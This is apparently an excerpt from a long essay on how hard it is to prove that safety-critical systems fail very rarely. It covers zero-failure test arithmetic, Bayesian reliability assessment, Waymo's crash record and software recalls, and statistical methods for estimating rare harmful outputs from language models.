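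A system can be within the failure limit and still fail the zero-failure test. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows has a 74% chance. Developers who want to pass therefore need a system that fails far less often than the limit allows, and a failed test is only weak evidence that a system is over the limit.

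### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

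That is the cheapest result worth having. Measuring the rate, or showing an improvement on human drivers, takes much longer:

| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
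| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A precise estimate of the death rate has to be based on many deaths, because the random variation in a count is about as large as its square root. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. Showing a small improvement takes even more miles because the two rates are so close. If driverless cars were 5% safer than people, it would take 215 billion miles to show it, or nearly 10,000 years for the 100 cars.

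This makes it hard to apply Kalra and Groves's argument that self-driving cars should go on sale once they are slightly safer than the average driver. By the same formula, it would take about 51 billion miles to show that the cars' death rate was 10% lower than that of human drivers. A regulator who adopted the policy could not tell from test drives when the cars had met its condition. The human death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the benchmark would be out of date by the end of a test lasting decades.

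The software researcher Derek Jones thinks the calculation is misleading. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones asked why it assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to permit mass use. That is a different question from whether cars already in mass use have proved safe enough. Jones's arithmetic is correct, but a fleet that large can drive those miles only after someone has approved mass use.

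Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone. They called for other methods, such as simulation and testing in selected scenarios, and for pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, one per billion flight hours, is much harder still to demonstrate. By the rule of three, an engineer would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of running a single copy of the system. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for over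 a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and they noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the problem. One was to measure how the failure rate falls during debugging, as programmers find and remove faults, and project that trend forward. They fitted such a trend to six experimental programs. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

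*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as debugging continues. Programmers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the ones that rarely cause any. In the test data for one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long period without failures.

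Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but they would still have to measure very rare failures. If each of three versions failed independently once in 100,000 hours, two would fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. That figure assumes independence, and checking the assumption means measuring joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures the engineers wanted to measure. If versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the system would fail about 300 times as often as calculated.

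A third way, which works for some systems, is to run inputs faster than they would arrive in use. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second has to process an enormous number of them to represent one flight. But if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 1.3 years. Many uses of AI are closer to the second case. An agent that decides a few loan applications a day could work through several years' worth overnight. Somebody would still have to judge every answer, though, and Butler and Finelli warn that judging an answer can take longer than producing it.

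Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt was now whether the simulated environment and the automatic checking of results could be trusted. They also rejected the interpretation of their earlier paper that no software can be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They wrote that they had set no such number because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

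### An even chance of lasting as long again

The earlier paper is best known for a different result, about how long a system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini treat this as a problem in Bayesian inference. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a set of beliefs held before the test about the failure rate, and revises it based on the results.

They make four assumptions. The failure rate, λ per hour, is constant, so that the time to the next failure follows an exponential distribution. The test is representative of use. Nobody changes the software. And the assessor starts out ignorant, in the particular sense of giving every value of λ the same weight. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the assessor's beliefs about λ have the density *t*₀ × e^(−λ*t*₀). For any given λ, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging that chance over the assessor's beliefs gives

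chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is only one in 11. An assessor would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

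Littlewood and Strigini admit that the assumption of ignorance is rather unrealistic, since an assessor usually knows something about how engineers built the system. So they asked what an assessor would need to believe before the test to meet the requirement after it. Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure, and the test is 1,000 hours long. In one of their examples, the assessor has to start with a 46% chance that the system will last a million hours, and a test without failures raises it to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from what the assessor believed before the test.

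The developer's track record is unlikely to provide that confidence. If an assessor has no prior opinion of a development method, and all *n* products made with it so far have succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes it is 11 in 12, the same as for the agent with ten clean approvals. Success here also means that a product met its extreme reliability requirement, which nobody can establish by testing the product.

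### Conservative Bayesian inference

Because so much depends on prior beliefs, the assessor needs a disciplined way to state them. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, a curve that assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few people have beliefs that detailed, so analysts often pick a mathematically convenient curve. The choice hardly matters with plenty of data, but it can determine the answer when there are few or no failures.

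Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor commits only to beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target." Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that least supports the safety claim and reports the resulting confidence.

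In their main example, they return to the 275 million miles. A company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and its assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that it has succeeded. The test only has to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior, meaning the one least favorable to this claim among those that fit the assessor's statement, puts all of its weight on two failure rates. For a test without fatalities, it gives a 90% chance that the cars only just meet the company's target and a 10% chance that they are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers.

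If 1,000 car designs in those proportions were each driven for 69 million miles, about 893 of the 900 good designs would have no fatalities. About 47 of the 100 bad ones would also have none, because even a human driver has a fair chance of covering that distance without a death. Of the 940 designs with clean records, 893 (95%) would be good. So 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, are enough.

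In general, if the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε, and wants to claim that it is no higher than *p*, the confidence after *n* miles without a failure is at least

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

provided that *p* is higher than ε. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million fatality-free miles instead of 69 million. One who starts with 50% needs about 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with 95% needs no miles at all, since the claim is already as well supported as it has to be.

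The method is strict in other respects. No number of failure-free miles will support a claim that the cars are safer than the company's target, because for any lower rate, the assessor's stated beliefs allow the true rate to be just above it. After one death, claiming fewer than about four deaths per billion miles requires about 1.15 billion miles under the Poisson bound but 3.9 billion under the conservative method, even with 90% prior confidence. The worst prior changes in this case to one where a good car has a death only once in 10^15 miles, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is one of the bad ones.

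An obvious objection is that the result depends too much on the assessor's opinion. A company that persuades its assessor to put initial confidence at 90% instead of 10% needs over 400 million fewer miles of testing. Strigini, one of the method's developers, agreed in the mailing-list discussion that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand, but answered that nobody would build a car without taking many precautions, so a calculation that ignores everything except mileage is less realistic. The method also states the disputed belief explicitly, so a skeptical regulator can replace 90% with 10% and recalculate.

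That is a good defense of the method but doesn't justify any particular prior. Zhao and colleagues are considering cars with a simple backup, such as a separate system that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. An assessor could have grounds for 90% confidence in such a design. It is hard to see what would justify the same confidence in an agent that consists of a large model with access to a company's accounts and no simpler backup. The researchers acknowledge that finding support for such strong beliefs still needs investigation.

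Analysts can also misapply the method, because the worst prior depends on the question. The prior that minimizes confidence in a bound differs from the one that maximizes the expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them makes the result too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) has since worked out the worst case for the chance that software will run without failure.

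### Evidence from a fleet of agents

The company with 100,000 agents has a limit of one serious harm a year, or one in 36.5 billion actions. By the rule of three, it would need about 110 billion actions without a serious harm to show that it meets that limit. The whole fleet would take three years to perform that many actions, and a pilot with ten agents would take 30,000 years.

Containment reduces the number of failure-free actions needed. If only one failure in 1,000 does serious harm, which the company would have to prove separately, about 110 million would be enough, and the fleet performs that many in roughly a day. The ten-agent pilot would still need 30 years, so a small trial could not provide enough evidence with or without containment. A single day is also a poor sample of a year, because it may not include a public holiday, month-end accounts or a change of tax rules. And 100,000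 copies that meet the same conditions on the same day do not provide 100,000 independent tests of the model.

The company would almost certainly replace the model before the three-year record was complete. Chambers, a systems engineer, argues that any claim based on safe operating hours stops being valid whenever someone changes a line of code or a parameter in a neural network. Chambers notes that in 2019 one faulty firewall rule at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the internet's traffic, took down a large part of the web.

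Zhao and colleagues reach a less absolute conclusion. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles in their example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, the new version needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. At 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is because the 90% confidence in the design applied to the old version, and the assessor has said only that the new one is probably no worse. A company that updates its model every few months would therefore need strong evidence that each update is no more dangerous to keep the benefit of its earlier record.

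Large fleets collect evidence quickly, but only by exposing customers to the risk being measured. Working around the clock, the 100,000 agents could accumulate the billions of hours that Butler and Finelli thought impossible within a few years. If the agents caused serious harm ten times as often as the company allows, the first case would come after about five weeks, on average, and the company could shut the fleet down. If they caused it twice as often, the first case would take about six months, on average, and a single case in that time would not show that the rate was double the limit. The company might reasonably carry on, and over three years the agents would cause an average of six serious harms instead of the three that the limit allows.

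## What the record of driverless cars shows

Driverless taxis are the largest public test so far of whether an AI system can act alone without failing too often or too badly. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and they cover more than four million miles a week. They crash much less often than human drivers. But several of their faults have been present in every car at once, and the crash statistics did not reveal them.

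### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer causing any injury. The first figure is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, but chance alone cannot explain the gap. Treating the human rate as known, the exact 95% interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. The previous release, Waymo (2026), reported reductions of 94% and 82% over 220 million miles, so the results barely changed as the mileage grew by almost a quarter.

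Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes in state records for the counties where its cars operate. It counts the passenger vehicles involved and divides by the miles such vehicles drove there, leaving out freeways. It counts vehicles rather than crashes because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If every human driver crashed once in 100 miles, always with one other car, there would be only one crash for every 200 miles driven. Counting crashes would then make a driverless car that also crashed once in 100 miles look twice as dangerous as the human drivers.

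Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for location, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which raises the human rate for those crashes by about 47%. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or for crashes in which an airbag deploys, and the reductions in those categories are at least as large, so the correction cannot account for most of the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

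The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which was one of Koopman's objections to using the average driver as a standard. To exclude drunk drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles sober people drive.

The cars' advantage varies with the type of crash. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's total. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, and a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

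### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reached a similar overall conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal government about crashes of highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car.

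That left 736 incidents with usable descriptions. The three researchers read each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. At least two of them had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged 22% of the incidents to be reportable or possibly reportable.

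Waymo's cars were in 64 of these crashes while driving without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

These rates depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They were unsure about 39 of the 64 crashes but counted them to be cautious. Without those, Waymo's rate would be 0.50 per million miles. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample would raise the rate to about 7.4 and unfairly make the cars look much worse than human drivers, because few people call the police about minor damage. The federal reports provided a partial check on the researchers' coding. They mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes classed as reportable and only 16% of those classed as not reportable.

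Results differed widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two reportable crashes there. San Francisco is where Waymo's own comparison finds the largest reduction in injury crashes, so the two studies seem to conflict. Most of the conflict comes from the human side of the comparison:

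| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's data: Waymo | Waymo's data: people | IIHS study: Waymo | IIHS study: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times that of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo adjusted for unreported crashes and gave more weight to the streets its cars use, while IIHS counted only reported crashes across the whole urban area around the city. The studies also cover different years. Even compared with the much lower IIHS rate, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

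The 35% figure covers crashes of every severity. It may be too low, because police records may miss many minor human crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. Injuries occurred in more than half of the human crashes in San Francisco's police records, but in only 29% of those in Phoenix's. Minor crashes probably go unrecorded more often in San Francisco, since California drivers have to report damage only above $1,000, while Arizona's threshold was $300.

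The study is limited because it covers no freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time, and because the cars were often empty. Waymo's own comparison also omits freeways. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody in it, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California still carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which makes injury rates look better. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have also fallen by 82%. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the improvement, though they must explain some of it.

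The researchers are also concerned about the federal data, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and they redact many of the crash descriptions. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash.

The study had no mileage figure for Cruise, a Waymo competitor owned by General Motors, so it could not calculate Cruise's crash rate. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in the study, nearly all of them in 2023. They would have needed to drive about 32 million miles to match Waymo's crash rate. The researchers thought that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. Backing crashes were also a larger share of Cruise's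 total. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the month that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it includes fatal crashes in its category of serious injury or worse instead of listing them separately.

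Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving automated vehicles in the federal reports through 2024. Over the same period, on non-freeway roads in the areas where Waymo operated, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is about twice the national death rate behind the 275-million-mile calculation, partly because it counts every driver in a fatal crash.) At the human rate, drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of having none. The exact 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate was 6.0 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. The record through 2024 therefore could not show that Waymo's cars were as safe as human drivers when measured by fatal crashes.

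The mileage is now more than five times as large, and human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or worse include any fatal ones, so its count of fatal crashes should be somewhere between zero and three. It could be higher if Waymo has not yet obtained the police report for a fatal crash, since it leaves such cases out of the category. Each possible count gives a different upper bound:

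| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles | Below the human rate of 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.3 | No |
| 3 | 2.9 | No |

If Waymo had had three fatal crashes, the best estimate of its rate would still be half the human rate, but the difference could be luck. A single crash could change this result, and so could small errors in the benchmark. The human rate is based on data from 2021 to 2024, and Waymo has driven most of its miles since then, some of them in Atlanta, which the IIHS study did not cover.

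Waymo also cites a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence that the software avoids mistakes people make, but the simulation does not test whether it makes mistakes that people would not.

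### Faults in every car at once

In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October after a media report about one such case, according to Michigan Public (2025). In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

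All 3,067 recalled cars had the fault. The feature for making way had not caused this problem before the prediction method changed, so the fault was an unforeseen interaction of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby describe. Miles driven with earlier releases therefore provided no evidence about it.

Police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, and no car hit anyone. The fault therefore does not show up in crash rates, even though passing a stopped school bus is plainly a failure. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced it would file a recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That claim is consistent with the citations, because a fleet can injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still have a dangerous fault around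 school buses.

A shared weakness can also go unnoticed until the surroundings change. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stalled. The company had to take them off the road because they could not cope without working signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. A whole fleet that stalls during an emergency can block streets across a city. Waymo's cars can request help from a remote worker in a confusing situation, but a power cut can leave many of them needing help at once, and a support team large enough for an ordinary day may be too small.

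The next recall came after an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on April 20, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The filing describes only this event, but the recall covered 3,791 vehicles because all of them would have behaved the same way. By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles.

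Errors in freeway construction zones have been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which cars drove into these zones: one in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, five more there on April 19, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. In Phoenix the cars drove past ramp closure signs. In the Bay Area they drove between cones, in some cases because the software gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

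Twelve of the 13 cases happened on two dates, which would be very unlikely if cars failed independently. Statistically, the 13 cases are closer to three independent observations than to 13. But a road crew is in more danger when cars arrive one after another.

### How recalls and software repairs worked

Waymo can correct a fault across its fleet faster than a regulator could correct a bad habit in as many human drivers, because it owns its cars and can change their software remotely. In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault in October 2025, the company decided on October 30 to send out a repair ahead of its normal schedule, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by November 17. The recall came afterward, as a formal record of the completed repair.

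Even so, the cars drove with the fault for about two months. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, but the citations continued until November 14, while the company was still updating the fleet. If the fault had caused collisions, many could have happened before Waymo repaired the last car.

Waymo can act faster by restricting where and when its cars drive. On the day of the flood, it barred them from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads while its engineers worked on a permanent solution. After the Bay Area cases in May, it suspended freeway driving while it looked for the causes. Waymo can impose such restrictions before it understands a fault, as long as it recognizes the conditions in which the fault appears. The restrictions make the cars less useful.

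Waymo updated its software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down inside them. It began returning cars to freeways on June 25, 2026, but the problem recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury.

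California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets as well. On November 20 it recalled 4,488 vehicles, and the interim remedy is to keep them off freeways. A separate recall that day addressed cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

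The department acted without waiting for a crash. No one had been injured, but a car driving at speed among road workers could easily kill several of them, and a count of past injuries doesn't capture that risk. Waymo's figures don't show that the risk is low, because the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

A single fault can also cause more failures in a larger fleet. Waymo's May 2025 recall covered 1,212 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025), little more than a quarter of the number recalled 18 months later. At the same failure rate per car, a bad software release would now cause nearly four times as many failures before anyone could withdraw it.

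Frequent updates also make the good overall record harder to apply to any one version. Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware versions, because dividing them would leave too little data for each. The 271 million miles therefore come from a series of systems, most of which are no longer in use. At four million miles a week, a new version would need about three and a half weeks without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its serious-crash rate was below the human benchmark, and about 34 weeks without a fatal crash to show the same for fatal crashes. The release with the school-bus fault could have passed the serious-crash test, since the fault caused no crashes.

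## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Waymo could measure its crash rate because its cars had driven millions of miles on public roads. A company that has not yet released a language model has only its tests, and a few thousand tests will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million answers. Since 2024, researchers have developed ways to estimate such rates without running millions of tests. Most of these methods deliberately make the failure more common, then correct the estimate to account for this. The methods have often worked where researchers could check them, but mostly on short answers and on failures specified in advance.

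### Why zero failures is not a rate

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write safer code for comparing two secret tokens. A plain comparison can take slightly longer when more of the secret matches, which helps an attacker guess it, so the model should use a function that avoids this timing difference. The model typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, either before or after the training.

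By the zero-failure bound, that result shows only that each version fails less often than about 1.5 times in 1,000 attempts, which isn't enough to tell whether the training helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it did.

They also cite an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 930, and a model that failed that often would fail more than 1,000 times in a million uses. A model that failed once in ten million uses would almost certainly also have shown no failures in 2,800 runs.

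More testing can solve the problem, but the tests would have to be very large. Measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, so measuring a rate of one in 100,000 would take nearly ten million answers, and a person or an automated grader would have to judge each one.

### Unusual inputs and unusual outputs

A language model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities that it calculates from the text so far. The same request can therefore produce a good answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. This means a failure can be rare because the input that causes it is unusual, or because the model seldom gives that output to a perfectly ordinary input. The overall rate combines the two:

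failure rate = sum over all inputs of (how often the input occurs × the chance of failure on that input)

Suppose two agents each fail on one request in 1,000 on average. One always fails on a particular 0.1% of requests, perhaps those with dates in an odd format, and never on the rest. The other has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on every request. If testers ran 100 randomly chosen requests 10,000 times each, they would see about 1,000 failures from the second agent but would have a 90% chance of seeing none from the first. To find the first agent's fault, they would need to test more requests, not repeat the same ones more often.

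Safety tests usually vary the request and sample only one or a few answers to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, letting the model choose each token at random. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, with no tricks added to get around the models' safety training. Before this sampling, the researchers collected one answer to each request with the model always choosing its most probable next token. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

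| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so most of Llama-3.1-8B's answers could still have been refusals. But a company whose users send such requests millions of times would see those rare harmful answers, and the single-answer test would have missed most of the requests that produce them.

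### Importance sampling

That experiment took more than three million answers per model. Importance sampling, an old statistical technique, can reach similar estimates with far fewer. Testers collect answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and then give each failure a weight to correct for the alteration:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × sum of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

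Here *N* is the number of answers sampled from the altered model. For each answer *x*, *h*(*x*) is 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not, *p*(*x*) is the probability that the real model would give exactly that answer, and *q*(*x*) is the same probability for the altered model. If the altered model gives some harmful answer 100,000 times as often as the real one, each appearance of that answer counts for only 1/100,000, which cancels the increase and makes the estimate correct on average.

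Suppose 1,000 answers from the altered model include 100 failures with an average weight of 0.00001. The failures' weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million for the real model.

Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, two failures that ordinary requests can cause, and it helped most where the failure was rarest. But the direct counts were rough. Ten failures in 10,000 answers are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 in 10,000, and 10,000 answers are too few to confirm an estimate of one in ten million.

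Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on events whose true rates they could calculate. In most of their tests, the "failure" was a particular token appearing in the output. The model calculates a probability for every possible token at every step, so researchers can work out how often a token would appear even if it never does. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the altered model. The estimates were still coarse. With 128 answers per estimate on the smaller of their two models, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

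### Failures that the altered model does not show

An estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose the real model in the example above also fails in a second way, once in 100,000 answers, which the alteration did not make more common. The true total is 11 failures in a million answers. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of missing the second kind of failure, and the estimate will then be about one in a million, 11 times too low. In the other 1% of samples, the second kind will appear, usually once, with a weight of 1, and the estimate will jump to about one in 1,000. These rare high estimates bring the average over many samples up to the true rate.

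The tester would see no sign of this problem in the sample. The 100 failures of the first kind could all have similar weights, which normally indicates a reliable estimate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that testers cannot use the weights they observe to certify that the altered model covers the failures they have not observed.

One safeguard is to run some of the tests in normal conditions. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes this approach for an adaptive cruise control system and a drone in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Its engineers use a statistical model to find conditions in which a failure is likely, such as a short gap to the car in front. They run some tests in those conditions and the rest in normal ones, then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If half the tests come from normal conditions, no failure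 can have a weight above 2, so one unexpected failure can't throw the estimate off by a factor of 1,000.

The safeguard limits the damage from a surprise but doesn't make unseen failures easier to find. If 500 of 1,000 tests come from normal operation and a certain kind of failure can appear only in those 500, seeing none shows only that it happens less than about six times per 1,000 runs in normal operation. Stronger claims require a reason to believe that the other 500 tests covered every important kind of failure. That is easier to believe for cruise control, where the danger depends on a few quantities such as speed and distance, than for a model that can write anything. DNV says that its bounds depend on such assumptions, including assumptions about how closely the simulator matches reality.

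### Extrapolating from a failure-prone model

Instead of weighting individual answers, Reichherzer and colleagues measure how the failure rate changes as the alteration gets stronger and project the trend back to the real model. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate often follows a roughly straight line over part of the range, which means that each step back toward the real model divides the rate by about the same factor:

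real model's failure rate = altered model's failure rate × e^(−*s* × *d*)

Here *d* is the distance between the two models, in steps, and *s* is the slope of the line. If an altered model fails on 10% of its answers and the real model is four steps away, with each step dividing the failure rate by ten, then the real model fails once in 100,000 answers. An error in the slope compounds with each step. If each step actually divided the rate by eight, the real model's failure rate would be about 2.4 times as high.

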